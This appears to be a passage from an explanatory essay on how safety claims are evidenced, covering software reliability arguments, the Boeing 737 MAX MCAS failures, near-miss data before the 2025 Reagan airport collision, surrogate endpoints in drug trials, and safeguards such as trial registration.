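In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers had used their arguments to defend existing practice, saying nobody could do better. Others wanted better practices but no numbers, because they thought demanding impossible figures encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one practice to another still has to argue that it leads to fewer accidents. They are most disappointed that the industry had kept so few records of what its methods achieved. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A few well-known cases, such as the secrets that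 Spectre exposed on computers running seL4, are not enough to calculate a rate.

### Betting that the software is perfect

Methods like those in DO-178C aim to remove every fault, so following them may give better evidence that a program has no faults than that it fails at a particular rate. Littlewood suggested that assessors estimate the chance that a program is perfect, meaning it will never fail however long it runs, and Rushby develops this idea. If that chance is 99.9%, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of failing the next time someone needs it, even assuming an imperfect program always fails.

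Rushby thinks the idea is most useful for a complex system with a simple monitor that steps in when something goes wrong. We can't multiply their failure rates, because they may fail together. But under his assumptions we can multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 uses and the chance of imperfection is one in 1,000, the combination fails at most once in ten million uses.

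Since about 2011 Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others have combined this idea with operating experience, in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose she believes that a program is perfect with probability p, and that otherwise it fails at some unknown rate λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is

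[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(t₀ + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λt₀)].

She then uses the λ that gives the lowest chance of survival. A very high failure rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one would hardly reduce the chance of survival, so the worst value lies in between. If p is 90% and the next period is ten times as long as the last, the program has at least a 93% chance of surviving it, compared with the 9% estimated by the observer who knew nothing.

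In 2021 Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars, where a company might start with a few vehicles and add more as they avoid accidents. The mathematics is sound, but most of the confidence in the example comes from the 90%, which the assessor has to justify. Without records of how often supposedly perfect software has failed, she has to rely mostly on judgement.

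Bishop has also proposed an argument that allows for imperfect software. If engineers ground the fleet after each dangerous failure and try to repair the fault, the expected number of accidents is at most

(number of dangerous faults) × (chance that a failure causes an accident) / (chance that a repair attempt succeeds).

If the system has one fault, each dangerous failure has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident, and each repair attempt has a 1-in-10 chance of success, we would expect ten dangerous failures but only 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If the fleet keeps flying during three-month repairs, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles. Bishop concedes that early passengers might face a higher risk, and that regulators did not accept such arguments. The low accident figure also depends on pilots or backup systems coping with nearly every failure.

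### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with a failure of MCAS, a function in the 737 MAX's flight control software. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. MCAS could act on a reading from just one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air.

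According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, Boeing's engineers rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because they expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it promptly. The permitted rate for a major failure is about 10^-5 per hour, 10,000 times the rate for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have required that no single failure could cause the activation, and the design would not have met that rule because one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

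Boeing tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. The test left out the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that a false sensor reading would also set off. In October 2018, a false reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault in March 2019, killing 157.

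A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the electric control of the tail. So two of the three flights the NTSB describes crashed. That proportion overstates the risk, because investigators learned of these flights through the crashes, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1-in-1,000 figure in Bishop's example.

The requirements allowed MCAS to respond to a false reading, so more testing of the software against them would not have exposed the problem. Certifiers had a chance to question the requirements when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development. JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, found that Boeing had not adequately re-examined its assumptions or consistently updated its safety assessments. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing and knew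 too little about MCAS to judge the work independently.

The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a failure and can respond in time, and to consider what happens if they don't. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew responds correctly.

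## What do near misses tell an industry about its risk of disaster?

A precursor is a recorded event that shares causes with an accident but does no harm. The Lion Air crew who landed safely with a faulty sensor, one flight before the crash, had experienced one. If engineers had worked out in time what happened on that flight, they could have grounded the aircraft. Airlines can collect precursors for as long as an aircraft flies, whereas certifiers have to judge it before it enters service.

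Airlines need precursors such as near misses because they have too few crashes to learn from. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted four fatal accidents on about 38 million airline flights in 2025, down from ten in 2024. Chance could explain much of that difference. If the true average were seven a year, we would expect four or fewer fatal accidents in about one year in six, and ten or more about as often. One year's crash count is therefore weak evidence of whether flying is getting safer, and almost no evidence about the safety of a particular airport.

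### How the industry collects them

Pilots often know about a near miss that nobody else noticed, but they may have caused it, so they need a reason to report it. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it, removes identifying details and publishes the reports in a database. The FAA is not allowed to use the reports to punish anyone.

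Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each report. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an airline can't discipline someone on the basis of a report the committee accepts, but the committee will not accept reports of gross negligence, drug use or deliberate violations.

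Flight recorders can reveal events that no pilot mentions. Under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines analyse recordings from ordinary flights, not just crashes. A second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools these recordings with staff reports and radar data. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. A contractor removes identifying details so that competitors will share their data. This confidentiality also limits access. Even the NTSB can request ASIAS data only about specific airline accidents, and the programme's board has to approve each request.

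When an accident does happen, the NTSB investigates independently of the FAA. It looks for causes and does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### What accident rates can show

According to ICAO, airlines had 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2024. But deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), uses a different definition and found 1.32 accidents per million flights. It counted eight fatal accidents, one more than in 2024, while ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell by more than half.

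The longer trend is more informative. By IATA's count, airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by nearly 40%. That is good evidence that flying became safer, but it doesn't show how much reporting and investigation contributed, because airlines also bought newer aircraft, installed better warning systems and changed how they trained pilots.

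Comparing airlines or regions does not settle the question either. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, but careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit. IATA also found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports required of them for 2019–2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19%, and the highest accident rate. But the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate and more accidents per flight than the world average.

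### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers often trace the assumption that near misses share causes with disasters to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. A worker who slips on an oily floor usually gets up unhurt, but occasionally breaks a hip. The oil causes both kinds of fall, so cleaning it up prevents both.

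Many managers came to treat the ratio as a law and assumed that halving minor injuries would also halve deaths. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody could find Heinrich's original records, and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Most workplace injuries are unrelated to process failures like the overfilled tower, so a falling injury rate did not show that the risk of an explosion was falling.

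Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind, so Texas City is stronger evidence against how people used his ratio than against the ratio itself. But if the ratio holds only for such accidents, a safety manager first has to find out which minor events could have turned into the disaster. The ratio can also change, as when an alarm turns collisions into near misses and saves lives without reducing the total number of dangerous encounters.

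### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a controller at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport asked an American Airlines regional jet to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. This took the jet over a helicopter route along the east bank of the Potomac, where an Army Black Hawk was flying south. The helicopter's crew said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a procedure called visual separation. The controller agreed. The two aircraft collided 278 feet above the river, killing all 67 people on board.

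Helicopters there were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet, but the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) calculates that one flying over the shoreline at 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The NTSB's list of causes in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's decision to put the route so close to the runway's approach path.

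The near misses before this accident shared causes with it. Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that earlier reports had described helicopters flying too high, poor communication with controllers, and single controllers handling both helicopters and airplanes. All three problems were present on the night of the accident. In one earlier report, from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned and asked for better separation along the river.

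### How many close encounters were there?

Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB announced that airplanes and helicopters had come close to each other 15,214 times in 39 months, during which the airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The NTSB's final report shows that other sources gave very different numbers.

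| What was counted near the airport | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 390 a month |
| Within 1,000 feet, on two helicopter routes | 2018–2025 | 65.6 a month |
| Within 500 feet, on the same routes | 2018–2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 2.2 a month |
| Close calls with helicopters reported by airline pilots | 2020–2024 | 17.9 a year |
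| Near misses in the Army's own system | 2019–2025 | 0 |

Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the first estimates of close encounters had conflicted with later ones and that the term had no standard definition. The FAA defined a "near midair collision" as a possible collision in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a pilot reports a hazard. But it had no agreed measure for the much larger number of encounters that might show where near midair collisions were likely. The largest count includes flights whose pilots were properly keeping visual separation, because radar data do not show what pilots and controllers had agreed. Without a fixed definition, an official can make the same airspace look alarming or safe by changing the distance that counts as close.

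A count also needs a denominator, the number of times the event could have happened. The 85 very close encounters amount to about one in 11,000 takeoffs and landings, but all 85 involved airplanes coming in to land, so the rate per landing is about twice as high. To estimate the danger at runway 33, the FAA would have had to count how often an airplane approached that runway while a helicopter was passing below.

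A near-miss rate can mislead even when its denominator is sensible. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Reagan airport, it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which ranked the airport 114th out of 257. An analyst relying on this rate would have seen nothing unusual. But the system does not issue these instructions to an airplane descending below 900 feet, so the rate excluded the most dangerous part of the approach to runway 33. The system still gives milder warnings there, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA).

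Even a good count of near misses does not reveal how often to expect a collision. Suppose each of the 85 very close encounters had the same chance of ending in one. Because none did, the calculation used for aircraft software gives 95% confidence that this chance was below

3 / 85 ≈ 3.5%.

With about 26 such encounters a year, the true rate could have been almost one collision a year. The FAA could not have predicted from these figures when a collision would happen, but it could not reasonably have concluded from them that the route was safe either.

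### Why the data did not lead to action

The FAA had most of the relevant data. In March 2025, Homendy said the agency could have used the same publicly accessible data as her investigators (Michigan Public, *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision*, 2025). But before the accident, the FAA had not used its radar records to track close encounters around the airport or helicopters flying above their altitude limits. When it later checked those records, it found that 49% of the helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of the route had exceeded the limit at least once.

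Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters in the area as risky. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. According to Homendy, the reviewers relied on subjective judgement, focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally check pilots' reports. Because visual separation was allowed, an encounter could be dangerous without breaking any rule.

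The Army's count of zero shows only that its pilots were not reporting. The brigade's safety manager said they had submitted no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. The Army also had no programme like FOQA for its helicopters because nobody had funded one, although Defense Department policy required it. When a helicopter set off an airliner's collision warning, the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator that did find out changed its procedures.

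Near misses can also make people more confident, because each one ends safely. Controllers used visual separation constantly, and it nearly always worked. Homendy explains that this makes it harder to notice when it is failing. Controllers also heard many false alarms. The tower's conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and a study Homendy cites estimated that 81–87% of such alerts need no attention.

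Some controllers at the airport did recognise the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to places on the ground.

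Controllers had identified this location as a risk more than a decade before the collision, but they lacked the authority to move the route, and those who had it did not act. This history partly answers the objection that the warnings are obvious only in hindsight. The objection still has some force because investigators knew exactly where to look, and other airports may have had equally worrying figures without a collision.

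Confidential reporting worked better at the tower than in the Army. Controllers filed about 40 reports a year and said they felt comfortable doing so. Yet some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Confidentiality does little to protect employees who have to keep pressing their managers about a problem after those managers have ignored a report.

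### Making someone answer

A requirement to review safety data does little good if nobody checks that the reviews take place. The FAA's rules required an annual review of every helicopter route chart, but the agency could not produce records of those reviews for Washington. In 2022 it began a new process for investigating patterns in encounters, then suspended the process after three months to revise it.

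The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved. It also wants the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out why pilots don't file reports. But the NTSB depends on others to act, and in September 2026 it rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). For example, the FAA had not agreed to require a cockpit system that could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

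The FAA has acted on other problems. Within two months of the collision, it closed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport, and in November 2026 it made permanent its restrictions on visual separation involving helicopters around many busy airports (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent*). But aircraft were still getting too close to one another in August 2026, when *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported on an encounter with the president's helicopter.

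US law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The controllers who wanted to move the route had no right to a reply. The FAA could give them one by requiring a named official to change the route, or publish the reasons for keeping it, whenever close encounters exceed a set rate.

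## When can a quick measurement stand in for the outcome that matters?

Airlines study near misses because crashes are rare. Similarly, deaths, strokes and broken bones may take years to occur in large enough numbers to show whether a drug works, so drug developers often measure something that changes sooner.

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the standard definitions of clinical and surrogate endpoints. A clinical endpoint reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in its place because they expect it to predict benefit or harm. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke, since many drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. Some trials ran long enough for researchers to count strokes, so drug developers could check the surrogate against the outcome itself.

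### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, irregular beats. Several drugs suppressed these beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would save lives. Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for dangerous or troublesome rhythms, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that looked harmless. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

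The sceptics got their trial, CAST, which began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. Participants had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each first tried the drugs openly while doctors recorded their heartbeat. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%), and only those patients went on to the main trial. The investigators then assigned them at random to the drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone being compared, which gave the doctors' theory its best chance.

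The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from abnormal rhythms, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

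Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them, and doctors already expected these patients to die more often than most. Less serious events would not have alerted them either, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups. Further heart attacks were also about equally common, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after one, compared with three on placebo. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

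Within a few years, cardiologists rarely relied on surrogates and normally ran large trials that counted deaths and heart attacks, according to a National Academies history. Specialists in other diseases could not afford trials of that size and continued to argue for surrogates.

### Why a better measurement may not mean a better outcome

The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote in 1996 that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Fleming's examples in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) show several ways a surrogate can mislead.

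Sometimes the measurement is not on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But raising the CD4 count with a drug late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission, because the low count does not cause it.

A quick measurement may also capture only one of several paths to the outcome. Some hospital patients carry gut bacteria that resist the antibiotic vancomycin and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered checking instead whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. But bacteria on the skin can cause the same infections, and a drug might clear one place and not the other.

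Researchers may reject a useful treatment if it works in a way that the surrogate measurement misses. Doctors planning to test gamma-interferon, an immune protein, in children prone to serious infections at first intended to measure only how well the children's cells killed bacteria. They later decided to count infections as well. The treatment cut serious infections by 70% but did not change how well the children's cells killed bacteria.

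A drug can also improve the surrogate and do harm by another route, as in CAST. This happened again in 2006 with torcetrapib, although its surrogate, LDL cholesterol, had a much better record, since statins had lowered LDL and saved lives. Torcetrapib, added to a statin, lowered LDL further and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but its trial ended early because patients taking it had more deaths, heart attacks and strokes. A surrogate that has worked for one class of drugs may fail for the next, because the new drugs may have different side effects.

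### Predicting patients and predicting treatments

A surrogate isn't justified just because patients with better measurements do better, though people often defend one that way. An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all heart attack survivors have a scarred heart. Everyone with a scar has many extra heartbeats, and 20% of them die within a year. Everyone without a scar has few extra beats, and 5% of them die within a year. A new drug stops the extra beats in 60% of people with scars but doesn't change the scars. Researchers give the drug to 1,000 survivors and a placebo to another 1,000.

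| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, many extra beats | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Placebo, few extra beats | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Drug, many extra beats | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Drug, few extra beats | 800 | 85 | 10.6% |

In both arms, patients with many extra beats are much more likely to die. The drug reduces the number of these patients from 500 to 200, but 125 people die in each arm. Applying the placebo arm's death rates to the drug arm would predict only 80 deaths (20% of 200 plus 5% of 800). That estimate is too low because the drug has moved 300 people with scarred hearts into the group that looks healthy, and they die at the same rate as before.

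The statistician Ross Prentice published a test in 1989 that catches this. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing their treatment should not improve our prediction of the outcome. The extra beats fail this test because, among patients with few of them, 5% die on placebo and 10.6% die on the drug.

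Baker and Kramer show in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) that a marker can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each arm of a trial and still be a poor substitute for it. Suppose a patient's risk of death is exactly 1% per unit of some marker on placebo and 2% per unit on a drug. If the drug lowers the average marker from 10 units to 6, the average risk of death still rises from 10% to 12%.

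The drug Epogen raises the proportion of red cells in the blood. In a trial on patients with kidney failure, every ten-point increase in that proportion went with a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose raised it by nearly ten points more than the standard dose, so one would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. But according to Fleming, the death rate was 30% higher on the high dose, probably in part because the drug caused blood clots.

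Prentice's test requires a surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment, which few measurements do. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the test may have made researchers too pessimistic about all surrogates. A surrogate can also pass by luck if a drug has a benefit and a harm that both bypass the measurement and cancel out. Researchers can apply the test to a drug only after they have counted the outcomes, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that drug.

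### Learning from many trials

Most statisticians now ask a less demanding question, which is whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. They collect past trials that recorded both measures and estimate each treatment's effect on both. Then they calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. The closer R² is to 1, the more accurately researchers could have predicted each trial's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. If R² is near 0, the surrogate would have been no help.

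Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe a real case that resembles the invented one. Some women with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and sometimes the surgeon then finds no cancer left. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, women whose tumours had disappeared relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across the trials R² was only 0.03, so a treatment that cleared more tumours was hardly more likely to prevent relapses. One reason may be that the drugs most easily clear tumours that were less dangerous anyway. Another is that doctors may treat a woman more aggressively after surgery if some of her cancer remains, which can make up for a weaker first treatment. Critics replied that the analysis included few trials and mixed different types of tumour and treatment.

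By contrast, R² was 0.85 when the surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, in women with another form of early breast cancer, known as HER2-positive. The women had surgery and then took drugs against the cancer.

A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. Progression-free survival is the time until a cancer grows or spreads by a set amount, or the patient dies. In advanced colorectal cancer, its R² with overall survival was 0.98 in ten early trials, but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. To explain the drop, Buyse and colleagues point to the better drugs patients can now take after their cancer progresses. The longer patients live after progression, the less their total survival depends on the time before it. However, *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* still found a strong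 relationship in 2022.

Progression-free survival has never been a good surrogate for overall survival in advanced breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for the disease based on progression-free survival, then withdrew the approval after further trials found no effect on overall survival. The drug is still used for colorectal cancer. The FDA therefore has to judge a surrogate for each disease and type of treatment, and sometimes again when treatment changes.

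Weir and Taylor describe a more practical use of the same data, calculating the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify expecting any effect on the outcome. If drugs that delayed tumour growth by one month often did nothing for survival, but drugs that delayed it by four months nearly always prolonged life, a regulator could require a delay of at least four months. Either calculation needs a large collection of trials that followed patients long enough to measure the outcome, and the result applies to a new drug only if it works in much the same way as the drugs in those trials.

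### What speed is worth

Waiting for clinical endpoints also carries a risk, because patients may die without a drug that works. In the HER2-positive trials, it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using relapse or death as a surrogate for death roughly halves the wait. Fleming says that the most reliable surrogates tend to save little time, because they are measured just before death. These trials are an important exception, since the surrogate saved about seven years.

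Shorter trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Companies usually file patents long before approval, so each extra year of trials leaves them less time to sell the drug without competition. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, cites economists who compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, with solid tumours, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. But the economists also estimated that shortening development by one year raises investment by 7 to 23%. Without surrogates, companies have good reason to neglect early treatment and diseases that progress slowly, because those trials take the longest.

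In 1992, during the HIV epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but the company may have to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that many of these confirmatory trials also measure surrogates, so a drug can receive full approval without evidence that it helps patients live longer or feel better.

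The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021. It reduced amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned in protest, Medicare restricted its coverage, and the manufacturer eventually withdrew the drug. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, later slowed decline slightly in a trial of about 1,800 people. Amyloid may therefore be a useful surrogate for some drugs, but doctors cannot tell from one modest success how much benefit to expect from the next drug that clears the same amount.

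Many less famous surrogates have had little scrutiny. In 2018 the FDA published a list of the surrogates it accepts, including 37 for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), by Joshua Wallach and colleagues, looked for published meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several trials) that compared treatments' effects on each of these 37 surrogates with their effects on patients. It found none for 22 of them, though some of those may still be good surrogates. Of the other 15, only three had consistently strong results, by the Institute for Progress's count.

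### Twelve years to approve a bone scan

Doctors have used bone density scans since the 1980s to diagnose osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile. Bone density lost credibility as a surrogate for fractures in the 1990s, when a trial found that fluoride made bones denser but did not prevent fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone and makes it more brittle, so higher density no longer meant stronger bone.

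In 2013 a group of academics set out to test whether bone density could reliably stand in for fractures with other drugs, which work by slowing the breakdown of bone or helping the body build more. Companies had measured both density and fractures in nearly every osteoporosis trial, so the group needed no new experiments. But the records belonged to many companies, some of which had merged or sold their drugs, and the group spent years finding the data and negotiating for it. Its total budget was about $2 million, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*. By 2018 it had combined about 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants. At least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65 for spinal fractures, and the same was true for fractures elsewhere.

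The FDA took another seven years to decide. On 19 December 2025 it accepted the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate in late-stage trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). This was the first surrogate to get through a programme that Congress set up in 2016 to let any company use a surrogate once the FDA had approved it. Because the group's work benefited the whole industry, each company had a reason to let others pay for it.

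A trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years and costs upwards of $500 million. The Institute for Progress expects trials that measure bone density instead to need 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million. It also expected them to take under 18 months, but the measure the FDA accepted takes 24 months.

Smaller trials are worse at detecting rare harms, however. Merck tested an osteoporosis drug called odanacatib on more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. Suppose a drug causes one extra stroke for every 200 people who take it. Giving it to 8,000 women in a trial would cause about 40 extra strokes, which researchers would probably notice, but giving it to 400 would cause about two. The FDA could also require a large safety study, but companies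 would then lose part of the saving from running a smaller trial.

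## What stops drug developers from seeing success that is not there?

Even a trial that counts deaths can give the wrong answer, because the people who run it usually hope the drug works. They can influence who gets the drug, how doctors judge patients' progress, which results they report and when the trial stops. Drug developers have a safeguard against each of these.

### Four safeguards

Randomisation prevents developers from mistaking a difference between patients for an effect of the drug. For years, women who took hormones after menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who did not, and many doctors concluded that hormones protected the heart. But the women who took hormones were also healthier and richer on average. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial, assigned women to hormones or a placebo at random, so the groups differed at the start only by luck. Results published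 in 2002 showed more heart disease among women taking oestrogen and progestin than among women taking a placebo.

Blinding means that patients and doctors do not know who is getting the drug, so their hopes cannot affect what they report. In a Canadian trial of multiple sclerosis treatments, two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient was getting. The neurologists who knew saw a benefit from one of the treatments, but the others did not.

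Investigators who measure many outcomes can also report whichever looks best. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one favours the drug is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%.

To prevent this, investigators register the trial publicly and name in advance the primary outcome, the one that will decide whether the drug worked.

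Finally, investigators who watch the results come in can stop the trial when chance happens to favor the drug. If the drug makes no difference, but they check after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. In many large trials, an independent monitoring board therefore reviews the interim results, which the investigators do not see, and requires stronger evidence for stopping early. The board can also recommend stopping a trial because of harm, as the one for CAST did.

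### Why did heart trials stop finding benefits?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
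| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Registered before publication | None | All 25 |

The best evidence that registration caused the fall is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to present those as their main results, the share of successes might have looked about the same as before 2000.

But 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the public register opened, so their investigators must have planned them before they could register them. And 23 of the 30 earlier papers named a primary outcome, although readers could not check when the investigators had chosen it.

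The kind of outcome also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were improvements in measurements such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, while later investigators more often counted deaths and heart attacks. This change cannot explain the whole fall in successes. When we roughly sort the trials and leave out those that relied on such measurements, successes still fall from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

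Kaplan and Irvin accept that better routine care may be part of the explanation, since a new drug has less to add when patients in both groups get good treatment. They doubt that investigators had switched to comparing drugs with more effective treatments, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. The NHLBI also had a larger role in designing the later trials, and may have chosen questions with less certain answers.

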